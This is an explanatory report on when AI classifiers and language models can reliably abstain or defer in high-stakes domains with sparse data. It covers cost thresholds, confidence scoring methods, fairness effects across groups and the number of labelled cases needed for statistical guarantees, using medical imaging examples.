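# Can AI systems reliably abstain in high-stakes domains where data are sparse?

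## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain, and when is it worth doing?

An AI system abstains when it withholds a definite answer because it has too little support for a reliable one. It may decline outright, state that it is uncertain, ask for a missing fact, or defer, which means passing the case to a person or another system. Researchers study abstention under the names "selective prediction" and "classification with a reject option". A chatbot's refusal to help with something dangerous is different because the system may be able to answer reliably.

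*TailBoost*, a 2026 paper on classifying skin cancer images, notes that collections of these images are often "long-tailed", meaning that a few common diagnoses supply most of the pictures and the rare ones supply very few. Suppose a program has learned from 20,000 pictures of ordinary moles, 4,000 of melanomas and 12 of a rare tumour, and a patient comes in with the rare tumour. A standard classifier spreads its probability over the labels it has and returns the most probable one, so it will give this patient a diagnosis, quite possibly "mole". Whether it should abstain, by returning no diagnosis, depends on why the case is hard, how harmful a mistake would be, and whether the program's probabilities indicate that it may be wrong.

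### Four reasons to abstain

Sometimes a question can't be answered because a fact about the case is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions for testing when language models abstain, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, and more training data won't supply the weight. Good experts also abstain when they lack such information. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), a neuroradiologist read 30 brain-scan series with slices removed and, given a choice of two kinds of tumour or "unsure", chose "unsure" every time. The solution is to ask for the weight or get the missing slices.

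Sometimes nobody knows the answer, perhaps because no one has ever tried the standard melanoma drug on the rare tumour. Kirichenko and colleagues separate such questions from underspecified ones by asking whether further details would make the question answerable. If not, answering it requires new research, so giving the system more existing text will not help.

Chance also limits what a system can answer. Two patients with the same tumour, stage and treatment can fare differently, so the question of whether a particular patient will relapse may have no better answer than a probability. More data can help a little by narrowing the estimate from "somewhere between 10% and 60%" to "about 30%", but they cannot turn 30% into a yes or no. A system that reports the 30% has given a good answer to the slightly different question of how likely a relapse is.

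Finally, the answer may exist, and a specialist may know it, but the model does not. The program with its 12 pictures is in this position, and this is the only one of the four reasons that more training examples directly fix. It also depends on the model, so a large model can be right to answer a question that a small one should hand off. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had each model attempt every question five times. They counted a mathematics question as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, if at least three did. They also report that current models tend to overestimate what they can do.

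Closing even this last gap does not always require new data. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes absent evidence from evidence that a model has but represents badly, for instance by reducing a scattered, irregular structure to one average. A better method can recover some of the evidence in the 12 pictures, but nothing that is missing from them.

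Textbooks use a coarser division between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from limited data. The boundaries also move. If someone discovers a gene that predicts relapse, what looked like chance becomes a missing test result. With very rare diseases, gaps in the model's training data are hard to separate from gaps in medical knowledge, because the world's specialists may have seen only a few dozen cases between them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2024 survey by Hendrickx and colleagues, draws a further distinction that matters for building systems, between ambiguity, where a case sits between two familiar answers, and novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data. A lesion halfway between mole and melanoma is ambiguous. The rare tumour is close to novel, and a program may be able to rule out melanoma fairly confidently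 but still be unable to identify the tumour.

### The cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs L points. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

This beats the zero for abstaining exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

If an error loses as much as a correct answer earns (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. At L = 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 70%, it earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. With L = 0, guessing never lowers the score, which is why students fill in every box on an exam that does not deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that some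 exams do deduct marks, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that recognise patterns. Chow's version sets a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller penalty c for a rejection, and rejects whenever the most likely answer has a probability below 1 − c. The two forms agree if c = 1/(1 + L), so a rejection penalty of 0.2 corresponds to L = 4 and a bar of 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system needs only to determine which side of the bar the probability falls on, not its exact value. At a bar of 80%, it should answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This leaves less to estimate when data are sparse, but no scoring rule can ensure that the system gets the side right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) says of an equivalent rule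 that the scoring gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can estimate its chance of success accurately.

The mathematics does not determine L. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026) notes that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator, and that even OpenAI's published guidance only ranks outcomes (correct, then no answer, then wrong) without assigning them numbers. In medicine, a single L is rarely enough. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole may lead to a death, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary biopsy, so a program should be much more certain before it clears a lesion than before it flags one.

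The zero for abstaining is also a simplification. Somebody usually has to make the diagnosis, and if the program defers, a specialist does. Say that the specialist is right with probability q and that asking costs k points in time and delay. Deferring then earns q − L(1 − q) − k, and a little algebra gives a new rule: the program should answer only when

p > q − k / (1 + L).

With L = 3, a specialist who is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the threshold is 85%, compared with 75% under the simple rule. If the tumour is so rare that the specialist is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 55%, because deferring to the specialist is now less useful. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* similarly proposes asking for a clinician's attention only where the expected fall in clinical risk justifies it. The value of deferring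 depends on how well the person who receives the case handles it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews the medical evidence and concludes that deferral relocates error rather than removing it.

### Answer rate, selective error and the curve between them

In practice, a system attaches a confidence score to each answer and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers, and the selective error is the error rate among those cases. Plotting selective error against answer rate as the threshold moves gives a curve that shows the trade-off between the two.

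Here are ten invented cases, ordered from the system's most confident answer to its least. The last two columns give the results if the system answers the case in that row and every case above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Case | Confidence score | Answer | Answer rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
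| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.84 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.77 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With no threshold, the system answers all ten cases and gets three wrong. A threshold of 0.9, the right one for L = 9, leaves three answers, all correct. A threshold of 0.75, for L = 3, leaves six answers with one mistake. That mistake, at case 4, was made with high confidence, so it raises the error in the middle of the curve. If the three wrong answers had had the lowest confidence scores, the system could have answered 70% of cases without an error. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, the selective error would have stayed around 30% at any threshold, and abstaining would have reduced the number of answers without making them more accurate. The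 right-hand end of the curve therefore shows how often the system is right overall, and the curve's shape shows how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that under the ideal rule, one can compute the error rate from the rejection rate alone. If a system raises its threshold slightly from, say, 80%, the additional cases it rejects each have about a 20% chance of error, so the errors can be added up from the cases dropped at each threshold. This method is appealing when labelled cases are scarce because it needs no correct labels, but it works only if the system's probabilities are correct.

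Much of the literature calls the answer rate "coverage". In work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers, "coverage" is the share of those sets that contain the true answer. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) uses the term this way. "90% coverage" can therefore mean that a system answers 90% of cases or that 90% of its sets contain the true answer. From here on, this report uses "coverage" only in the conformal sense.

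Published results often quote a single score, which can be badly misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model looks safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the bolder one. But the bolder model looks more capable because it gives right answers to 72% of all questions, compared with under 5%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, since the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. As Zhang and colleagues remark, even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones. A fair test compares the models' selective error,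 the share of given answers that are wrong, at the same answer rate.

The two models can be ranked for a particular use once someone sets the penalty for an error, L. At L = 1, the bold model scores 0.64 points per question and the cautious one about 0.05. At L = 9, the bold model scores exactly zero, the same as a system that never answers, and the cautious one scores 0.045. The cautious model scores higher once L exceeds about 8.4, so two hospitals that penalize errors differently could rightly buy different systems.

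### Why sparse data hurt three times over

The most obvious effect of sparse data is that more answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in a simplified setting where facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only its initial training should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but it can't teach it the missing facts.

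Sparse data also make a model's confidence scores less reliable, which is worse than making its answers less reliable, because abstention depends on those scores to catch bad answers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (Fumera et al., 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities it uses contain errors. For example, a model that has seen very few cases of a rare condition can assign it a probability near zero for every patient. The model will nearly always be right, but it will also give confident negatives to the few patients who have the condition.

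Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found something similar in intensive care. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, they tested models that predict 25 conditions from patient records and chest X-rays. The main model's average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was only about 2 percentage points, but it was about 49 among patients who had the condition in question. Part of the larger gap comes from looking only at ill patients. If one patient in ten in some group is ill and the model gives each of them a 10% probability, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its prediction for the ill patient is 90 points off. The effect of abstention is harder to explain this way. Dropping the uncertain cases should have made the model better at telling patients with a condition from those without, but its average score fell from 0.739 to 0.705 on the standard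 measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is modest and varies a great deal between conditions, and the data come from a single benchmark, but on average abstention was a poor safeguard here.

Sparse data also make abstention hard to test. In the table above, a threshold of 0.9 gave three right answers out of three, but a system with a true error rate of 63% would still get all three right about one time in twenty. Even the neuroradiologist's 30 out of 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. Abstention leaves fewer cases to test. If a hospital has 50 confirmed cases of a rare tumour and the program answers a fifth of them, only ten cases can be used to estimate its selective error. The average over all patients will not reveal a high error rate on rare cases, because they barely change it.

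To abstain reliably, a system must meet three conditions. First, its selective error, the error rate among the cases it answers, must be low. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, a system whose selective error exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is 10% at L = 9, is worse than one that never answers. Second, it must answer often enough to be useful, including on rare cases. A skin program that answers only about ordinary moles can have a low error rate but doesn't help with tumours. Third, it must meet both conditions on new kinds of case that nobody has yet been able to test it on, such as patients from another country or a disease absent from the training data.

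## How does a model decide which cases to decline?

Abstention methods differ mainly in how they score confidence. They may use the probability the model gives its own answer, disagreement between several models, the case's distance from the training examples, or a component trained to predict errors. Methods that learn to defer also estimate how well a human would do on the same case.

### The highest class probability

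A neural network that classifies images gives each label a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The simplest design uses the largest probability as the confidence score and needs no extra training.

The top probability can mislead because the network's labels always share the full 100%, even if a tumour's true type isn't among them. A single number also discards most of what the network has computed about an image. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives the example of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision network that represents each image as 768 numbers before assigning a label. These numbers can vary in 768 independent directions, and for any given image, small changes in 767 of them leave the top probability almost unchanged. The network can therefore give a lesion a 95%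 probability of being a mole even if it differs from every mole in the training data.

Some systems use entropy instead, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels:

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and with four labels it can reach 1.39. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) used both entropy and the top probability in a model that sorts brain scans into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The model abstained if the top probability was below 60% or the entropy was above 1.0. Probabilities of 62%, 13%, 13% and 12% have an entropy of 1.08, so the model would abstain. With 62% and 38% on just two labels, the entropy is 0.66 and the model would answer.

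Without abstention, the model got 34 of 1,000 test images wrong. The rule withheld 18 images (1.8%), including 12 of the 34 errors, which cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 3.40% to 2.24%. Withholding 18 images at random would have left the rate at about 3.40%, while withholding 18 errors would have cut it to 1.63%. The rule uses a radiologist's time efficiently, since they would catch two errors for every three images reviewed. But the model still gave 22 wrong answers, each of which it had assigned a probability of at least 60%.

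A stricter threshold might have caught more of the errors. Nobody can calculate how many, or how many correct answers it would also have rejected, because the study did not keep the probabilities for individual images. Alshamlan also can't rule out having chosen the thresholds on the test images, which would make the result look better than it should. This was not a test of sparse data either, since even the smallest class had 140 test images. A second model in the study, which graded gliomas, recognised only 19 of 212 image samples from low-grade tumours, so one model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed.

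### When a good ranking is enough

Suppose a hospital's specialists have time to read 20% of its scans. The system can send them the 20% with the lowest confidence scores, so only the order of the scores matters. If we square every score in the ten-case table above, 0.98 becomes 0.96 and 0.41 becomes 0.17, but the same two cases go to the specialists.

This changes once the hospital sets a penalty for errors. At L = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, the system answers six of the ten cases with the original scores but only four with the squared ones, though the ranking is the same. To apply such a threshold, the system needs scores that are calibrated at least near it, so that answers with a score of 0.75 are right about 75% of the time.

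A model also needs more than calibration to decide which cases to decline. A model that is right about 90% of patients and gives every answer a probability of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same, so they can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. The average confidence of Alshamlan's model (96.4%) nearly matched its accuracy (96.6%), yet it still issued the 22 errors.

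Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on small photographs in 100 categories. This common correction divides all the raw scores by the same constant. It improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap between the model's ranking and a perfect one. A correction that keeps the cases in the same order of confidence doesn't change the error rate on answered cases at a given answer rate. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are more than two labels, but the effect is small. Grouping scores into bins can make the ranking worse, because the cases within a bin become tied and the system has to choose between them at random.

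Both properties are hard to check for a rare disease. If a hospital has 12 labelled cases with scores spread between 0.4 and 1, perhaps two or three will fall near a threshold of 0.75, which is far too few to tell whether answers with scores near the threshold are right 75% of the time or 40%.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. If one network gives a lesion a 90% chance of being a melanoma and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. But the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, whereas two networks that both give 50% may simply reflect an ambiguous lesion. An ensemble can use either the average probability or the amount of disagreement as its confidence score. In Rabanser and Papernot's comparison, averaging five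 networks brought the ranking closer to perfect than any other method they tried.

Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that takes less, because it uses a single network. It runs that network many times on the same case, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

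Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout can both miss errors that all the models share. If the 12 training pictures of a rare tumour all show pale lesions, five networks trained on them may agree that a dark one is a mole. Disagreement shows how much the answer depends on chance events in training or on which units are switched off, so it may not reveal a gap in the data that affects every network.

Small datasets also make it hard to tell whether a disagreement score works. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, used dropout on 1,000 patient records, which may be synthetic. They found twice as many errors in the most uncertain third of test cases as in the least uncertain third. But their percentages imply only ten errors among 150 test cases, with six in the most uncertain third, one in the middle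 and three in the least uncertain, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Distance from the training data

A model can also abstain when a case lies far from its training examples. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, so systems usually compare the network's internal representations of them. One common score is the distance to the nearest training examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case is from the centre of a class, adjusted for how spread out the class is.

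A Gaussian process builds distance into the prediction itself. Its designer chooses a similarity function, which states how strongly the outputs for two inputs should be correlated, and the method then works out how much each training example reduces the uncertainty about a new case. Take the simplest version, with a starting variance of 1 and one training example measured without noise. If its correlation with the new case is ρ, the remaining variance is

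1 − ρ².

A close match with ρ = 0.9 leaves a variance of 0.19, while a distant one with ρ = 0.1 leaves 0.99, almost as much as before. This is attractive when data are sparse, because uncertainty rises as cases become less similar to the examples. But the variance depends on the similarity function, and 12 pictures provide little evidence about which differences between lesions matter. For example, a function that ignores colour will rate a strangely coloured lesion as similar to the examples.

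Distance to nearby training examples is also a poor predictor of ordinary mistakes. Shin and Kim compared class probability with 18 other scores on photographs that differed from the training data, for instance through blur or an unusual artistic style. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On ViT-B/16, the figure was 85% for class probability and 49% for distance. Many errors occur on images that look normal, while many odd-looking images are easy to classify.

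Distance helped a little when Shin and Kim combined it with the class probability. Their method measures how typical an image is of the class the network has chosen, using only features that do little to separate the classes. The combination matched or beat the class probability alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, but the average gain was only 0.1 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and 0.9 on the weakest network. The method can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class, such as a rare tumour that closely resembles a mole. It also relies on the distance to the 100th-nearest example of the chosen class, so a class with 12 pictures would need a different and noisier version.

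### Rejectors trained with the predictor

Designers can also train a network to decide when to abstain. SelectiveNet has one output that predicts the label and another that accepts or rejects the case. Training reduces the error among accepted cases while keeping the share of cases accepted near a target. Deep Gamblers treats each prediction as a bet in which the network can spread its stake over the labels or keep some of it in reserve, and a large reserve is a signal to abstain. ConfidNet adds a component to a trained classifier and trains it to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label.

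A trained rejector can pick up patterns that a fixed formula misses, such as frequent mistakes on blurry pictures of one kind of lesion, but it needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from. A large network can memorise its 12 pictures of a rare tumour and classify them all correctly during training, leaving the rejector no errors from that class. Holding some pictures back would reveal more errors but leave the classifier even fewer to train on.

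### Do the elaborate scores work better?

For years, researchers tested these designs in separate fields with different measures. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared them on the same tests, which included data from new hospitals, corrupted images and unfamiliar classes. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the model's highest class probability, taken from either a single run or an average over dropout runs.

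One task was to detect cancer in tissue slides, first from the hospitals that had supplied the training data and then from a new hospital. The table shows the selective error averaged over all thresholds, which depends on both how often each network is wrong and how well its score ranks the errors.

| Network | Confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Class probability | 1.01% | 14.3% |
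| Convolutional network | Class probability, averaged over dropout runs | 0.69% | 15.1% |
| Convolutional network | ConfidNet | 0.50% | 13.2% |
| Convolutional network | Deep Gamblers' reserve | 0.41% | 21.8% |
| Vision transformer | Class probability | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Vision transformer | Class probability, averaged over dropout runs | 0.005% | 30.4% |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.12% | 9.5% |

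Deep Gamblers had the lowest error of the convolutional versions at familiar hospitals and the highest at the new one, so a hospital that picked the best method on its own data could have picked the worst one for another hospital. Dropout slightly helped the vision transformer on familiar slides but made its error almost five times as high on the new ones. ConfidNet beat the class probability in both settings, but on photographs of wild animals its error was 14.3%, against 6.2% for the class probability. Results on the slides varied a lot between training runs, so the changes in ranking matter more than the exact figures.

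Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had put the simple score at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons. Computers often round 0.99999999 to exactly 1 when they store probabilities, so the most confident answers become tied. On one set of photographs, storing the numbers more precisely raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 86% to 95%.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat the class probability across a range of medical datasets. Shin and Kim's comparison four years later largely agrees, since their own method improves on the class probability by combining it with something else. The main encouraging result for a method that needs more computation comes from Rabanser and Papernot's tests, where five-network ensembles did best. The class probability also has little to tune, which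 helps when there are few labelled cases.

### Learning to defer

Under the earlier rule for deferring, the model answers only when p > q − k/(1 + L), where q is the specialist's chance of being right. That rule used the same q for every case, but specialists also find some cases harder than others. A method called learning to defer estimates q separately for each case.

Suppose the program is 70% likely to be right about each of two lesions, with L = 3 and a penalty of k = 0.2 for asking a specialist. The first is an unusual-looking melanoma, which specialists get right 95% of the time. The program should answer only if its own chance of being right exceeds 90%, so it defers. The second is a tumour that specialists identify only 60% of the time, so the threshold is 55% and the program should answer. A fixed confidence threshold would treat both lesions alike.

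In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a way to train a model to defer to a human. They add "defer" to the model's list of labels and record a human's answer for each training case, along with the true label. Training raises the probability of the true label and, when the human was right, the probability of "defer" as well. Given enough data, the model learns to defer where the human is more likely to be right than it is. Simpler systems ignore whether the recipient of a deferred case would be right. For example, Yang and colleagues train language models to delegate questions to a stronger system, using labels that record only whether the original model could solve each question.

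The method requires human answers as well as correct labels, and in a rare disease both are scarce. Suppose a specialist has diagnosed 12 cases of the rare tumour and got nine right. Their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, so the program's threshold could be anywhere from 38% to 90%. Pooling several doctors' answers gives a larger sample, but then q describes an average doctor, who may be much better or worse than the one who receives the case.

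### Abstention can help most patients and fail a few

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested five image and text datasets and found that abstention raised average accuracy in all of them. However, when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the worst-off group gained, but less than others. With the model answering half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in that group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

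In one of their medical examples, a model trained on X-rays can learn to associate fluid around the lung with a chest tube, because doctors often treat the fluid with one. The model may then confidently report "no fluid" for patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed. Abstaining on low-confidence cases doesn't remove these errors.

In a hypothetical population, such a shortcut works for 900 patients and misleads the model about 100. The figures are based on a bell curve of confidence in each group and the same threshold for everyone.

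| Group | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients, no abstention | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| 900 patients, with abstention | 559 | 549 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 patients, no abstention | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 100 patients, with abstention | 34 | 11 | 23 | 32% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, but each answer the small group receives is less likely to be right than before, even though the group receives fewer wrong answers in total. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy in groups that start above 50% and steadily worsens it in groups that start below.

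A model can also disadvantage small groups by answering too few of their cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so a model with a single threshold declines more of their cases. Whether that hurts them depends on who handles the declined cases. *FairlyUncertain*, a 2024 benchmark, found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not remove the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups.

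Jones and colleagues tested a remedy called group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy was then more even across groups before any abstention, and abstention consistently improved it in the worst-off group too. The method requires someone to identify the groups and label them in the training data, which is difficult when nobody has yet noticed that the model does poorly on patients without tubes. A group of 12 patients is also of little use for training, because a network can memorise them without getting better at diagnosing the next one.

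Other remedies change the rule for abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that also withholds predictions it flags as unfair, which narrowed the gaps in error rates between demographic groups in data on reoffending. When a group is too small to support a firm estimate, the method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) draws on the larger group to which it belongs, and abstains only if the evidence rules out every fixed answer. This avoids declining people merely because few others are like them, but it can mislead when the small group differs from the larger one, as patients with a rare tumour differ from other patients with skin lesions.

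## What does a statistical guarantee promise, and how many cases does it need?

A confidence score ranks a system's answers, but it doesn't give the selective error, which is the share of answers above a given threshold that are wrong. A hospital can estimate the selective error, and put an upper limit on it, using a calibration set of labelled cases that the system did not train on. Alternatively, it can use conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the true one. Both guarantees work with any model and any confidence score, however poor, but they assume that new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, which is often untrue.

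### How many correct answers does it take?

A skin program that gets 20 out of 20 calibration cases right may still be wrong fairly often. The standard upper limit is the error rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With a true error rate of b, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − b)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 cases, the limit is about 14%. If the program makes a few mistakes, the limit is the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many mistakes or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. The table shows how many answered cases are needed to reach a given limit.

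| Target for selective error | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

At L = 9, the program's selective error must stay below 10% for it to be better than one that never answers. To show this with 95% confidence, a hospital would need 29 right answers and no mistakes. If it has 12 confirmed cases of the rare tumour and the program gets all of them right, the 95% upper limit on its selective error is 22%. Only answered cases count, so a program that gives an answer for one in five tumour patients would need about 1,500 confirmed cases to reach 299 answers.

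Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this requirement eases as data accumulate (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*). They set thresholds for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on school science questions with a target of 10%. With 25 labelled questions, no threshold met the target, as expected from the table. The model could answer an average of 28% of new questions with 50 labelled questions, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

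Wrong labels in the calibration set make the problem worse. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the answer rate of another model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most of the model's answers were right, so random flips mainly made right answers look wrong, and the model abstained more than it needed to, which is wasteful but safe. Labeling errors would be more dangerous if the doctors who label the cases made the same mistakes as the program, because its errors would then count as right answers and the limit would be too low.

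### The price of trying many thresholds

The figures in the table apply to a threshold that the hospital fixes in advance. In practice, it will want to try many thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most cases while meeting the target. The more thresholds it tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to meet the target by luck. If it tried 20 and each limit had an independent 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low would be 64%. Real thresholds share many of their cases, so the true figure is smaller, but it's hard to say by how much. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds and works however the limits are related. With 100 thresholds, certifying a selective error of 1% takes 757 consecutive correct answers, up from 299 for a single threshold.

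*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reduced the number of cases needed by trying fewer thresholds. Its method ranks the calibration cases by confidence and starts with a threshold near the middle. If the upper limit on the error rate is below the target, the method lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range left to search, so with 5,000 calibration cases the search takes only 13 steps, and a 1% target requires 554 cases.

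One test of the method used small photographs in ten categories and a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong. The target was an error rate of at most 1% on the images the network answered, with only a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. After calibration on about 5,000 images, the network answered 79% of about 5,000 other images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With 100 categories and a target of 2%, a less accurate network answered only 21% of images. The method limits the error rate on answered images, but how many images the network can answer depends on the network and its confidence score.

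A stricter threshold doesn't always give a better guarantee. Suppose 59 cases pass a threshold and the program gets them all right, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 5%. If a stricter threshold leaves only 20 cases, all of them right, the limit rises to 14%, although the program may well be more accurate on the cases it still accepts. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern with images of skin lesions and lymph node tissue. As their networks declined more cases, the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell because too few cases remained. Using 10,000 calibration images of tissue instead of 1,000 let them guarantee a higher accuracy.

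### Guarantees for language model answers

A language model can have the same kind of guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a method in which the model answers each calibration question ten times. The confidence score measures how much the ten answers agree in meaning. The method grades the model's answers as right or wrong, then computes the upper limit on the selective error at each threshold. It keeps the threshold with the highest answer rate among those whose limit is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

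Dong and Shinnou tried this on seven fairly small open models, well behind today's best. They randomly split each set of questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows their results on multiple-choice commonsense questions with a target of 5%, using the Clopper–Pearson limit. The last two columns are averages over only the splits in which a threshold qualified.

| Model | Error rate if it always answers | Splits with no threshold | Answer rate | Selective error |
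|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 0 | 66% | 4.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 0 | 66% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 0 | 57% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 34 | 18% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 86 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 100 | – | – |

The method worked well for the better models. Llama-3.1-8B answered more than twice as many questions as Qwen2.5-3B despite making more errors overall, so its confidence score must have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

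The result for Vicuna-13B shows a weakness in the guarantee. The method found a qualifying threshold in only 14 splits, and the average selective error in those splits was above the target. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the method will either find no threshold or find one that meets the target. This doesn't mean that a threshold is probably safe once the method has found it. If a target is nearly always unattainable, many of the few thresholds found may come from calibration sets on which the model happened to make unusually few errors. A hospital that tries one model after another until one passes runs the same risk, unless it corrects for the number of models tried.

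Dong and Shinnou's theorem also does not cover their experiments. They prove the guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the Bonferroni correction, but their experiments try every score in the calibration set as a threshold, without the correction. They justify this by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction because it checks thresholds in a preset order and stops at the first failure. Their algorithm instead checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes. The table is still good evidence that the method usually works on these questions.

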